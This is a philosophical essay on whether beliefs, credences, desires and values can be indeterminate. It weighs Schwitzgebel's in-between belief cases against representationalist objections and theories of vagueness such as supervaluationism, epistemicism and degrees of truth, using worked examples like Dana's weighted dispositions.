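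*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* gives the example of Cynthia, who has four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She presumably believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles there, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She can't have stored all of these beliefs separately, so representationalists say that she stored a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest. But this counts too many things as beliefs. Anyone who knows the rule about adding up digits can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, yet most people don't seem to believe it until they have done the sum. And since everything follows from a contradiction, a person with contradictory representations might tacitly believe everything.

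That last worry seems answerable. If Geraldine keeps her two beliefs about Adam in separate stores, she won't ordinarily use both as premises in one argument. But the theory then requires definite facts about where one store ends and another begins, as well as about what is in each.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could test for core beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect people to take longer to judge what they have to infer than what they have stored. They admit exceptions, since recalling an old password may take longer than making an easy inference. Schwitzgebel doubts that we could separate such delays from the time it takes to understand the question. So representationalists can say that there is a definite answer about Juliet, but they currently can't reliably find it.

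Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that any respectable version of their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". They expect yes-or-no ascriptions to fail in many cases, and they trust the science of belief over ordinary talk. So they agree with Schwitzgebel that "she believes the races are equal" is a poor summary of Juliet, but disagree with him about whether a better theory would give a definite description instead.

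### Are the dispositions only symptoms?

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) think that Schwitzgebel has mistaken the effects of a belief for the belief itself. What a belief leads us to do depends on everything else in our minds. Most people who believed a cup contained hemlock wouldn't drink from it, but Socrates believed it and drank. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may leap out of bed to catch a train, or may pull up the duvet. It is hard to name anything that believing Napoleon died on St Helena disposes a person to do, except say so if someone asks and she wants to be helpful.

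A dispositionalist can include the other attitudes in the stereotype. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, gives the example of a believer who is disposed to go to the kitchen for her grandmother's chocolate cake if she wants a piece. Two people can then share a belief and behave differently because they want different things. Moore and Botterill reply that the list of conditions would never end. That doesn't defeat the view, since Schwitzgebel never thought anyone could finish the list. But their Napoleon example shows that some stereotypes contain very few dispositions, which makes them hard to match only in part. We should therefore expect fewer in-between cases among beliefs about distant facts than among beliefs that affect how we feel and live, the kind Schwitzgebel mostly writes about.

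The objection is also weaker for attitudes other than belief. Moore and Botterill regard beliefs as information and contrast them with traits such as greed, which do show up in behaviour in characteristic ways. They say that a man who "believes he is God's gift to women" has an attitude and not really a belief. Valuing family over work looks more like his attitude than like knowing where Napoleon died, so someone could accept their whole argument about belief and still think that Dana's valuing family over work consists in a pattern of dispositions.

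Moore and Botterill sort Schwitzgebel's cases by mechanism. They treat the case of Konstantin's surname as a problem of access. Antonio has conflicting beliefs, one aroused by religious settings and the other supported by argument. Juliet has a conscious belief in tension with information that only lower-level processes can use. They compare her to people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can steer around objects there. Ben may have an old belief that the bridge is open, or he may just be following a habit while half awake.

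This is more informative than saying that all four are in between, because it suggests what would help each of them. A reminder may be enough for Ben but clearly isn't for Juliet. But Moore and Botterill don't claim that the mechanisms settle what these people believe. They say that knowing someone has a certain representation isn't the same as knowing what she "really believes at the personal level", and they accept some indeterminacy there. They reject Schwitzgebel's theory of belief, but their conclusion about these cases is close to his.

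### Contradiction or falling short

Borgoni (2014) argues in *Dissonance and Irrationality* that the verdict gives the wrong results when people ascribe beliefs to themselves, and that it misses the psychological conflict behind their behaviour. She thinks some of these people have two contradictory beliefs. In *Dissonance and Doxastic Resistance*, Borgoni (2015) adds that a person who judges a belief false but can't get rid of it is irrational in a specific way that philosophers hadn't properly identified.

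This explanation is appealing. When Juliet notices how she treats her black students, she may be horrified, and she would naturally think that she believes something she knows to be false. Telling her that she merely has an incomplete set of egalitarian dispositions would seem far too mild. But if she has two contradictory beliefs, it is obvious what is wrong with her.

A defender of the in-between verdict can include Juliet's horror and her attempts to correct herself in the description of her dispositions. He can also criticise her without saying that she has contradictory beliefs. On Tumulty's account, the stereotype for a belief includes norms, such as not affirming both P and not-P, and someone who breaks them is believing badly. Whether we should attribute contradictory beliefs depends on the person. If Juliet has a racist view that she uses in her reasoning and keeps having to reject,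 Borgoni's description is better. If she is only slower to notice talent in some students than in others, it isn't clear what her second belief would be.

Tumulty defends indeterminate verdicts with a case of ordinary forgetting. Frances knows that her close friend Harry cares a great deal about his birthday, which is on 13 April, but she is overwhelmed at work that day and doesn't send a card or call. Did she believe on 13 April that it was his birthday? If we say no, we make her too much like a new colleague of Harry's who has never wondered about the date, even though a cake in a bakery window would have reminded only Frances. If we say yes, Tumulty thinks we have to explain her inaction by some further state, such as a feeling that Harry doesn't matter, but people sometimes forget things that matter to them. Tumulty prefers to say that Frances wasn't fully acting as a believer would,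 and compares her to someone who can't quite carry the tune of "Tea for Two" but needn't be singing another song instead.

The comparison is a good one, but Frances is a poor case for it. Moore and Botterill point out that a heavy mental load can block access to a belief. Frances's work could have blocked her access without changing what she had stored or how much she cared about Harry. She believed his birthday was on 13 April, but it didn't come to mind. The same explanation fits Ben on the road to the bridge. It doesn't fit Colin, another of Tumulty's characters, who sincerely praises sharing the housework equally but is slow to do any chore that nobody will see. Reminding him of what he agreed to wouldn't make him more eager to do those chores.

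### What ordinary speakers could tell us

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested their cases of knowledge without belief on people who had no theory to defend. Their evidence makes it easier to say that Ben knows the bridge is shut without fully believing it, but it doesn't show that he is in between believing and not believing it. Someone who says "he knows it, but he doesn't believe it" has given a definite negative answer about belief.

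Disagreement about a case wouldn't show that it is indeterminate either. Suppose a hundred people read about Juliet, and sixty say she believes the races are equally intelligent while forty say she doesn't. The sixty may use "believe" for what a person sincerely judges, and the forty for how she lives. The two groups may have filled in the story differently. Or the case may be borderline, so that people who had to answer yes or no chose more or less arbitrarily, as they might if asked whether a man of five foot eleven is tall.

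A better survey would let people answer that neither description is quite right, and would ask the same people again later. If people use "believe" in two different ways, each person should be confident and give the same answer both times. If the case is borderline, many should hesitate, choose "neither" or change their minds. The survey would also have to avoid vague sentences. Moore and Botterill mention someone who feels a few drops of water and isn't sure whether to call it rain, but that doubt is about what counts as rain. Even a clear majority for "neither" would show only how people use the word "believe". It wouldn't count against Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, since they already expect ordinary ascriptions to break down.

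### Which cases survive

The rival accounts predict different behaviour. If a person has a belief but sometimes fails to access it, a reminder at the right moment should bring her behaviour into line with it. If her credence changes with the setting, her bets, plans and statements should agree within each setting and change together when she moves to another. If she has two beliefs in separate stores, bringing one to mind should speed up the conclusions that follow from it but not those that follow from the other. The in-between account fits best when reminders don't help and her dispositions don't fall into two neat groups. These tests are hard to run, though, and a representationalist could always explain a failed one by supposing that there are more stores.

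On another view, we shouldn't expect either theory to win. *Lack of Attitude* (2026), a chapter in the same collection as Schwitzgebel's, treats belief ascriptions as useful, idealised models of unconscious dispositions. Such a model can fit one person well and another badly, and when it fits badly, there may be no hidden belief that explains why.

Several of the examples no longer look indeterminate. Roshini has an inconsistency that she would correct as soon as she saw it, and much the same is true of Ellen and her Spanish nouns. Ben and Frances have a belief that doesn't come to mind. The prankster is certain that the ice is thin. The fading surname is a more plausible borderline case, because there may be no exact moment when Schwitzgebel stops having the belief. Some philosophers of vagueness, however, would say that there is such a moment but nobody can know when it is.

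The cases of Juliet, Geraldine and Antonio are harder to settle. Separate stores of belief would explain Geraldine's changes of mind quite well, and Antonio may be a believer in church and an unbeliever elsewhere. But on this account Geraldine believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't. That is a definite report of what she has stored, but her husband couldn't tell from it which belief she will act on tonight.

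The objections are weakest against cases in which the mixture is lasting, no new information or reminder would remove it, and the person's words, feelings and plans don't form two complete patterns. Colin may be such a case, and Dana is one if the facts about her are as we supposed. Someone could still claim that Dana's mind contains a definite ranking, but would need evidence for it beyond the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

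## What do theories of vagueness say about in-between cases?

Suppose Dana has no hidden ranking, so that once we know all her dispositions, there is nothing more to learn about what she thinks. The sentence "Dana believes that family matters more than work" could then be false, partly true, or neither true nor false, or it could be true or false in a way that nobody can discover. Philosophers of vagueness have worked out possibilities like these in detail, though mostly for simpler words such as "tall" and "bald".

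### One scale or several

A borderline case of a word is something to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A man of five foot eleven is a borderline case of "tall". Because height is a single scale, we can agree on exactly how tall he is and which men are taller. The only open question is how much height a man needs to count as tall.

Other words have no single scale behind them. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, mention "religion". Social movements can resemble religions in many respects, and it isn't clear how to weigh these against each other. "Believes" is like this too, at least if believing something means matching its dispositional stereotype. We have to decide how much of the stereotype someone must match and how much each part counts. The weighting causes most of the trouble in Dana's case, because what she says points to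 family but how she spends her weekends points to work.

### Supervaluationism

The best-known theory of borderline cases is supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed for vague words in *Vagueness, truth and logic* (1975). It starts from the idea that we could make a vague word exact in several ways without going against its meaning. Each of these ways is called an admissible precisification. For example, we could set the minimum height for "tall" at 177, 180 or 182 cm, but not at 120 cm.

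Suppose those three cutoffs are the only admissible ones, as in an example of Alxatib and Pelletier's. A man of 185 cm is tall on all three, so "He is tall" is supertrue, meaning true on every admissible precisification. If he is 170 cm, the sentence is superfalse. If he is 179 cm, he is tall with a cutoff of 177 but not with one of 180 or 182, so the sentence is neither supertrue nor superfalse. Supervaluationists usually say that truth is the same as supertruth, so they conclude that the sentence has no truth value in this case.

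Fine argues that penumbral connections, which are logical ties between borderline statements, defeat simpler approaches that give borderline sentences a third value and extend the ordinary rules for "and" and "or" to cover it. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, borrow an example from Timothy Williamson in which a man is drifting off to sleep. "He is awake" and "he is asleep" are both borderline, but "he is awake and he is asleep" is plainly false. If the value of an "and" sentence depended only on the values of its parts, "he is awake and he is asleep" would have to be as borderline as "he is awake and he is awake". Supervaluationists avoid this result because the man is on only one side of the line between waking and sleep, wherever we draw it.

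They also use the word "determinately". "He is determinately tall" is true when "he is tall" holds on every admissible precisification, and false otherwise.

### Dana's scores

To apply this to Dana, we can score each part of her pattern from 0 to 1, using invented numbers, where 1 fits someone who thinks family matters more and 0 fits someone who thinks it doesn't. Dana gets 0.9 for avowal (what she sincerely says), 0.8 for reasoning, 0.2 for planning and 0.3 for feeling. A person believes that family matters more if the weighted average of her scores is at least 0.6, and disbelieves it if the average is 0.4 or less. Someone who had never thought about the subject would get about 0.5 and count as neither believing nor disbelieving it.

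The result depends on the weights. If we give avowal 0.4, reasoning 0.3, planning 0.2 and feeling 0.1, Dana's total is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.67,

and she believes it. The table compares this talk-heavy weighting with two others. It also includes Dana's sister, who scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, and her brother, who scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 because he rarely talks about family but goes home at five.

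| Weighting (avowal, reasoning, planning, feeling) | Dana | Sister | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk-heavy (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.67, believes | 0.76, believes | 0.55, neither |
| Even (0.25 each) | 0.55, neither | 0.675, believes | 0.625, believes |
| Life-heavy (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.37, disbelieves | 0.54, neither | 0.73, believes |

If these three weightings are all admissible, it isn't supertrue that Dana believes that family matters more, and it isn't supertrue that she disbelieves it. It also isn't supertrue that she neither believes nor disbelieves it, because that is true only on the even weighting. But it is supertrue that she neither determinately believes it nor determinately disbelieves it. So an in-between case isn't a third state on a par with believing and disbelieving.

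"Dana believes it or she doesn't" is still supertrue, because she either believes it or doesn't on each weighting. This is an instance of the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true. But "Dana believes it or disbelieves it" is not supertrue, because it is false on the even weighting.

Some comparisons are also supertrue. Dana's sister scores at least as high as Dana on every item, so she scores higher overall on all three weightings. It is therefore supertrue that she holds the view more fully than Dana does, although it isn't supertrue that she believes it. The comparison depends on using the same weighting for both women each time, which is a penumbral connection like the one between "awake" and "asleep". It is indeterminate whether Dana or her brother holds the view more fully. This couldn't happen with height, because any two borderline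 tall men could be ordered by measuring them.

Supervaluationism has some odd consequences, and Iacona, in *Vagueness and Relative Truth*, lists three that critics have pressed.

- "P" and "it is true that P" come apart. On the talk-heavy weighting Dana believes that family matters more, but it isn't true that she does, since truth requires all the weightings to agree.
- An "or" sentence can be true when neither half of it is, as with "Dana believes it or she doesn't".
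- Some ordinary rules of inference fail. We can safely infer "Dana determinately believes it" from "Dana believes it", because if one is supertrue then so is the other. But "if she believes it, she determinately believes it" isn't supertrue, since it fails on the talk-heavy weighting.

Iacona prefers to keep the precisifications and give up supertruth, so that a vague sentence is true or false only relative to a precisification. We would then say that Dana believes it on the talk-heavy weighting and not on the others. This is close to Schwitzgebel's advice to say in which respects someone is like a believer. (Fine has since moved away from supervaluationism to an approach on which vagueness concerns a whole range of cases and not merely a single case.)

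Schwitzgebel isn't a supervaluationist, and he gives up both excluded middle and the principle that every statement is true or false. But in a footnote to his 2010 paper, he offers a translation for readers who want to keep both principles. They can count "she believes P" as true only in determinate cases. In an in-between case, it is then false that she believes P and false that she believes not-P, but true that she "in-between believes" each.

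This is easy to use, but it makes "Dana doesn't believe that family matters more" simply true, and that was one of the two plain answers that seemed not quite right. A supervaluationist doesn't have to accept that sentence, but she does have to accept "Dana believes it or she doesn't" without accepting either half, which many people find just as strange.

### A hidden cutoff

Epistemicists, most famously Williamson, think that "tall" has an exact cutoff and that we can't know where it is. In effect, they think one of the supervaluationist's precisifications is the correct one. Their main argument, applied to Dana, goes as follows.

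1. Dana believes it or she doesn't.
2. If she believes it, then it is a determinate fact that she does.
3. If she doesn't believe it, then it is a determinate fact that she doesn't.
4. So there is a determinate fact about whether she believes it.

Supervaluationists accept the first line and reject the two "if" statements. Epistemicists can accept all four and keep ordinary logic, which is an advantage.

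*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* nevertheless describes the view as "beyond belief". Science needs to distinguish facts that we can't find out from questions that have no factual answer. Some details of a black hole's interior may be impossible to discover, but they are still facts. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was any fact to verify. It is hard to believe that there is an undiscoverable fact about whether a moderately wealthy man is "rich", as there may be about the interior of a black hole.

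An epistemicist about "believes" would have to posit exact weights as well as an exact cutoff. If we learned that planning has a weight of 0.23, we would know more about the word "believes" but nothing more about Dana, and her husband couldn't predict her weekends any better. The epistemicist's hidden fact therefore differs from the stored beliefs that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum posit, which are supposed to explain what people do.

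### Degrees of truth

Another approach treats "Dana believes it" as true to some degree between 0 and 1. This fits the way we talk, since "kind of" is often the natural answer. But the usual rules for combining degrees give implausible results. On these rules, an "and" sentence is as true as its less true half, and "not P" has a degree of 1 minus that of P. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* adapts an example from Rosanna Keefe in which Tek is taller than Tim and both are borderline tall. If "Tek is tall" has a degree of 0.5 and "Tim is tall" has a degree of 0.4, then "Tim is tall and Tek isn't" gets 0.4, the same as "both of them are tall", even though Tim can't be tall if Tek, who is taller, isn't.

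Iacona and Iaquinto avoid this by deriving degrees from precisifications. They give each precisification a number for how admissible it is, make these numbers add up to 1, and define

degree of truth of P = the sum of the numbers for the precisifications on which P is true.

If the talk-heavy weighting gets 0.5, the even one 0.3 and the life-heavy one 0.2, then "Dana believes it" is true to degree 0.5 and "her sister believes it" to degree 0.8. "Dana believes it and her sister doesn't" is true to degree 0, as it should be, and "Dana believes it or she doesn't" is true to degree 1.

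Degrees defined this way obey the laws of probability, so it is easy to misread Dana's 0.5 as an even chance that she is a believer. Someone who read it that way would look for more evidence, but no evidence about her would move the figure towards 0 or 1.

Stephen Schiffer thinks that half-belief in a borderline statement is of a special kind, which he calls vagueness-related partial belief. If we toss two fair coins, A and B, our credence that A lands heads and B lands tails should be 0.25. Suppose instead that A is borderline shiny and B is borderline old, and that we half-believe each of these things. It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that both A is shiny and B is old, although under probability theory our credence should again be 0.25. MacFarlane finds the idea compelling but shows that Schiffer's rules conflict. In one case, four numbers that should add up to 1 add up to 0.97.

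### Nothing to be ignorant of

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, starts from what we say to each other. Suppose you can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full, and a friend who can't see it asks whether it is pretty full. "Yes" would lead him to expect a fuller glass and "no" an emptier one. "I don't know" would also mislead him, because he would think you couldn't see the glass well. It is better to say "about two-thirds". If he had asked whether the glass was at least 65% full, "I don't know" would have been right.

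Dorr concludes that our reluctance to say "yes" or "no" about borderline cases has nothing to do with ignorance. This fits Dana's husband well. If a relative asks him whether Dana thinks family matters more, he won't want to give either answer, and "I don't know" would suggest that he and Dana hardly talk.

Most philosophers think that if it is indeterminate whether P, then nobody knows that P, but Dorr's theory rules this out. If Dana's husband failed to know that she believed it, there would be something he was ignorant of after all. So it must be indeterminate whether he knows that she does. Dorr also defends excluded middle. He thinks that calling a borderline paint chip "red or orange" sounds odd because it invites the question "which is it?", not because it is untrue.

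One of Dorr's examples suggests a difficulty for Schwitzgebel. If a glass contains a few drops of water and someone asks whether there is water in it, a bare "yes" would be true but misleading. So a case isn't necessarily indeterminate just because a plain answer would mislead. Defenders of the pro-judgment view could say that "Dana believes that family matters more" is also true but likely to mislead anyone who wants to know about her weekends. Dorr distinguishes the few drops from the glass that is two-thirds full by asking which answers would break the conventions of the language. "No" would break them in the case of the few drops and "yes" wouldn't, but with the glass that is two-thirds full, neither answer does better than the other. It is hard to say which case Dana's resembles, because speakers who use "believes" for sincere judgement may be following a different convention from those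 who use it for how a person lives.

### Which weightings count?

Supervaluationists face much the same problem when they decide which precisifications are admissible. Weatherson's *Many Many Problems* (2003) reports Neil McKinnon's objection that we have no plausible theory of when a precisification is acceptable. García-Carpintero's *Supervaluationism and the Report of Vague Contents* quotes Williamson for the standard answer, that a precisification must complete a word's meaning without contradicting anything already in it.

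That rules out 120 cm for "tall", but it is less helpful with "believes", because people disagree about what its meaning already includes. Zimmerman and Gendler might admit only weightings that give avowal and reasoning at least 0.7 of the total. Dana's lowest possible score would then be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so it would be supertrue that she believes that family matters more. Hunter, who thinks that conduct reveals belief, might require at least 0.85 for planning and feeling. Dana's highest possible score would then be 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.39, so it would be supertrue that she disbelieves it. People who disagree about cases like Dana's are therefore disagreeing about which weightings to admit, and supervaluationism can't settle that. Schwitzgebel needs his other arguments, about what we want belief ascriptions for, to show that the talk-heavy and life-heavy weightings are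 both admissible.

The purpose of a conversation can also narrow the range of relevant weightings. If we are choosing a speaker for a debate about family and work, only weightings that give the most weight to what she says may be relevant, and "yes, she believes it" would then be supertrue.

Even so, the range of admissible weightings has no sharp edge. If avowal and reasoning may count for 0.7, it is hard to see why they may not count for 0.69. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. For example, Dana's sister is a believer on the talk-heavy and even weightings and falls short only on the life-heavy one. If it is doubtful whether the life-heavy weighting is admissible, it is doubtful whether she is an in-between case or simply believes that family matters more.

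Sayball (2009), in *Supervaluationism, Penumbral Connections, and the Nature of Higher-Order Vagueness*, notes that Fine meant his theory to cover this as well. One way to do that is to treat "admissible" as a vague word with its own precisifications, but the same question then comes up about those. Iacona and Iaquinto let admissibility fall off gradually, but that requires exact figures like the 0.5 and 0.3 above, which are no easier to justify than a sharp cutoff. Schwitzgebel concedes that his translation has the same problem, since some people will fall between determinately believing something and in-between believing it. We should therefore expect some people to be clear in-between cases and others to be doubtful ones, with no exact list of either.

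### Reporting vague thoughts

Another of Schiffer's objections concerns reports of what people say and think. Suppose Renata says that Harry is bald. On a supervaluationist account, "Renata said that Harry was bald" seems to be true only if it is true however we make "bald" exact. But then Renata must have said that Harry had fewer than 5,000 hairs, that he had fewer than 5,001, and so on. She obviously said none of these things. *Attitudes, Supervaluations, and Vagueness in the World* (Pinillos 2014) adapts the objection to belief. This version affects Dana directly, because "matters more" is vague and she has no opinion about exactly how many hours of work an hour with her children is worth.

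Supervaluationists have two main replies. García-Carpintero argues that a word can refer to something different inside a report. When we describe Harry, "bald" refers indeterminately to various exact properties, but when we report Renata's thought, it refers to the imprecise way she was thinking of him. Schiffer objected to an earlier version that this gives up a main attraction of supervaluationism, keeping vagueness out of the world. García-Carpintero answers that the theory only needs to keep vagueness out of the world apart from minds and language, and that people's vague thoughts are part of the world in a broader sense. The other reply, which Pinillos attributes to Weatherson, is to make the report and the reported thought exact together. Whatever cutoff we choose for "bald" in the report, we also choose for Renata's own word, so we never attribute to her a number she didn't have in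 mind.

Making them exact together seems the more natural reply, since we used the same device to compare Dana with her sister. In any case, the objection concerns vagueness in what a person believes, while the in-between cases come from vagueness in the word "believes". Geraldine could be in between believing and not believing that Adam smoked marijuana at least once last week, even though that thought is about as exact as ordinary thoughts get.

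### What people say about a man of five foot eleven

Schiffer also objects that supervaluationism doesn't fit how borderline cases strike us. If "Harry is bald" were neither true nor false, he argues, we should feel no temptation to say that he is bald or that he isn't, but we feel both temptations. To test what people say, Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5′4″ to 6′6″. For each man, the students marked four statements "true", "false" or "can't tell". The students disagreed most about the man who was 5′11″.

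| Statement about the 5′11″ man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Students were more willing to reject a statement than to accept its opposite. When asked about a man of borderline height, 44.7% said it was false that he was tall, but only 25% said it was true that he was not tall. Supervaluationism predicts this because neither statement is supertrue in a borderline case, so people can reject both. Few students chose "can't tell", which is some evidence against epistemicism, although someone who doesn't know an answer may still prefer to guess.

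Surprisingly, 44.7% of the students accepted "he is tall and not tall". That is a contradiction on every precisification, so both supervaluationists and epistemicists have to count it as false. Of the students who said that the man was neither tall nor not tall, 53.7% also accepted the apparently opposite claim that he was both.

Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by giving "tall" two readings: a strong one, on which a man is tall if he is tall on every precisification, and a weak one, on which a single precisification is enough. The weak reading matches how subvaluationism, a rival theory, defines truth. They suggest that listeners normally choose the strong reading because it is more informative. But nobody could be "tall and not tall" on that reading, so listeners switch to the weak one, on which the phrase means "borderline".

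If this is right, "she does and she doesn't" is a sensible thing to say about Dana, and we don't have to suppose that she has two contradictory beliefs. But "tall" depends on only one scale, height, and the students saw all five men side by side. We can't say whether "believes" works the same way until someone repeats the experiment with descriptions of people like Dana.

### Vague credence

Indeterminacy can affect degrees of confidence, or credences, as well as beliefs. In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani asks how confident you are that her neighbour has a tin of sardines in her kitchen cupboard. Your credence that a fair coin will land heads is exactly 0.5, but for the sardines you might say 0.352 when you could just as easily have said 0.353.

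Betting doesn't help pin down your credence here. In a method due to Bruno de Finetti, you name a rate, and a bookmaker then decides whether you will buy or sell a bet at that rate. If the bet pays £10 on heads, he makes you buy it for £8 if you name 0.8, or sell it for £2 if you name 0.2. You can protect yourself only by naming your real credence. But with the sardines you would pick a number on a whim, and in slightly different circumstances you would have picked another.

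Many philosophers respond by representing your state of mind with a set of credence functions, which together might assign the sardines every value from 0.3 to 0.4. Mahtani suggests instead that the word "credence" is vague. She compares it to "resting heart rate", the rate at which your heart would beat if you were at rest. Your heart would beat at a slightly different rate if you were lying down in a cool room than if you were sitting up in a warm one. It is better to say that you have a resting heart rate but the phrase doesn't pick out one exact number, and to treat the phrase as supervaluationists treat "tall".

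The two accounts use similar mathematics but differ about what is imprecise. On the set view, the set describes you, and it may have sharp limits. On Mahtani's view, the meaning of the word "credence" varies between precisifications, and each one gives you a single exact credence. She argues that this makes it simpler to compare two people, or one person at two times, and that it allows for higher-order vagueness in a way that the set view doesn't.

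Neither account implies that Dana is unsure whether family matters more than work, and she isn't. The three weightings are ways of making "believes" exact, not levels of confidence. By contrast, your confidence about the sardines is hard to pin down only within a narrow range, and you are unsure throughout that range. If we recorded Dana as having a set of credences from 0.37 to 0.67, we would confuse a fact about the word "believes" with a fact about her, and readers of the record would think she needed more information about whether family matters more than work.

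## Can desires and values be indeterminate too?

Most of the cases so far have been about belief, but Dana's calendar program also has to act on what she wants and values. Much of the argument about belief carries over, but wanting raises two further problems. Someone may clearly want a thing even though nothing determines what would count as getting it, and she may compare two options without preferring one or finding them equal.

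### Liking ice cream, sometimes

In his general account of attitudes, Schwitzgebel offers the motto that to have an attitude is "to live a certain way". He means this to cover small wants as well as large ones. Someone who prefers a plum to a peach may do almost nothing about it, but she would do, think and feel many things if somebody offered her fruit. As with belief, a person can have some of the dispositions that make up a desire and lack the rest.

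One of Schwitzgebel's characters, Alfred, is a regional manager who owes his position partly to favours from an older colleague, Bertie. Alfred tells his spouse that he is grateful, and means it. At other times he resents the connection and wishes he had risen without help. Alfred would react gratefully if Bertie walked in looking rumpled and insecure, but not if Bertie looked sleek and confident. He has both dispositions now, while he is busy with a client's account and not thinking about Bertie. Schwitzgebel thinks the right answer to "is he grateful?" is "kind of".

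Schwitzgebel's early paper on belief has a similar example about desire, in which someone greatly enjoys ice cream on some occasions and detests it on others, without an excuse such as grief or having already eaten too many sweets. There may be no answer to whether she really likes ice cream. She isn't confused as Geraldine is about her son, because the standards of rationality are stricter for beliefs than for desires. Schwitzgebel thinks social pressure plays a larger part here. We are uneasy about people who don't fit our stereotypes, and we push them to fit, though only lightly over something as minor as ice cream.

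But we could describe this person more simply, as someone whose desires change. A man who wants coffee at eight but not at ten has stopped wanting it, and he isn't a borderline case of wanting coffee. Desires come and go in a way that beliefs shouldn't, so Rowbottom's idea that an attitude changes with the situation is more plausible for desire than it was for belief. The ice-cream eater may have a definite craving on Monday and a definite aversion on Tuesday. Only her standing attitude, whether she is someone who likes ice cream, would then be indeterminate. A friend with her at the ice-cream counter can ignore that attitude, unless he is also stocking her freezer for the month. Dana's program is like a friend stocking the freezer, because it books events weeks ahead.

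### Valuing one thing and wanting another

A nineteen-year-old neighbour of Schwitzgebel's, whom he calls Ethan, owned an expensive new pickup truck but went to community college because he couldn't afford a four-year college. Suppose Ethan generally lives as if the truck matters more than his education. We could say that he values the truck more, thinks it is more important, or wants it more. Schwitzgebel thinks these attitudes involve largely the same dispositions, though each centres on slightly different ones. "Wants" perhaps emphasises a visceral attraction and "values" something more intellectual. If Schwitzgebel is right, and Dana is in between believing and not believing that family matters more than work, she is almost certainly also in between valuing family more and not valuing it more.

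These differences of emphasis also allow a simpler account of Dana, in which she definitely values family more and definitely wants work more. Many people value their health and want another cigarette, and we don't call their values or desires indeterminate. This account would fit Dana if she saw work as a temptation, regretted her lost weekends and kept resolving to change. It fits less well if she plans her working weekends calmly and takes more pride in a success at the office than in a good day at home, because pride and calm planning are also part of valuing something. Still, we should rule this explanation out before we call anyone's values indeterminate.

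### A desire with no settled content

It can be unclear whether someone has a desire, or what the desire is for. In the case of the ice-cream eater, it is clear what ice cream is but unclear whether the person likes it. In other cases, a person obviously wants something, but the facts don't settle what.

The history of physics provides a model for this. People before Newton used "heavier than" without distinguishing an object's mass from its weight, which depends on the pull of gravity. Nearly everything they compared was at the surface of the earth, where mass and weight are almost exactly proportional. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* asks what they would have meant by calling an object on the moon heavier than one on the earth, if the first had more mass but weighed less. Their use of the word doesn't favour either mass or weight enough to settle the answer. But if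 one object had both more mass and more weight than another, it was determinately heavier in their sense.

Now suppose Dana has told her program that she wants "family Saturdays". When her daughter was small, the whole family stayed at home on Saturdays, so Dana could be at home and with her daughter at the same time. These days her daughter swims at a pool across town while the others stay at home. Dana has never asked herself which of the two she wanted, because she has never had to choose. On both readings, she would be satisfied with a Saturday at home with everyone there, but not with one at the office. But her words fit both staying at home and going to the pool, and so do all the Saturdays on which she was happy.

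If the program asked, she might say at once that she meant time with her daughter. If she would give that answer however the question came up, her dispositions had arguably already settled what she wanted, and the program's record was just incomplete. But if her answer would depend on who asked and what she had been thinking about, her desire was indeterminate on this point.

Settling one such question may leave others open. After Newton, "more massive than" seemed exact, but Einstein's work showed that the phrase had covered both greater rest mass and greater momentum per unit of velocity. Similarly, even if Dana chooses the pool, she may never have distinguished spending time with her daughter from watching her, which is mostly what parents do at a gala.

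Sometimes no short phrase describes an attitude well. In an example Schwitzgebel adapts from Robert Audi, a man crossing a stream avoids a rock. It may be indefinite whether he thinks the rock is craggy, slippery, unsafe or a poor foothold, because his thought isn't detailed enough to settle which. Other attitudes are too complex for a short phrase to capture. Schwitzgebel might call a man named Girard a buffoon because that is the best short description he can give, although his view of Girard is more nuanced. "Family Saturdays" may be shorthand of this kind.

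A program could satisfy a desire with indeterminate content for years without anyone noticing a problem, as long as the outcomes the desire might be for kept occurring together. But if it is indeterminate whether someone has the desire at all, as with the ice cream, the problem arises in ordinary circumstances.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

Economists and decision theorists usually work with preferences, which compare two options. The notation *x* ≽ *y* means "she likes *x* at least as much as *y*".

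- She prefers *x* to *y* if *x* ≽ *y* holds and *y* ≽ *x* doesn't.
- She is indifferent between them if both hold.
- She has a gap between them if neither holds.

A person's preferences are incomplete if they contain at least one gap. From the outside, a gap looks a lot like indifference, since someone may shrug or toss a coin in either case. The small improvement argument is meant to tell them apart. Philosophers often illustrate it with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose a student, Mina, faces this choice.

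1. Mina doesn't prefer the legal career to the musical one, and she doesn't prefer the musical career to the legal one.
2. We improve the legal career slightly, say by adding £500 a year to the salary. She prefers the improved legal career to the original.
3. She still doesn't prefer the improved legal career to the musical one.
4. If she had been indifferent between the original two careers, she would now prefer the improved legal career to the musical one, because it is better than something she liked exactly as much.
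5. So she wasn't indifferent. Since she had no preference either, she has a gap.

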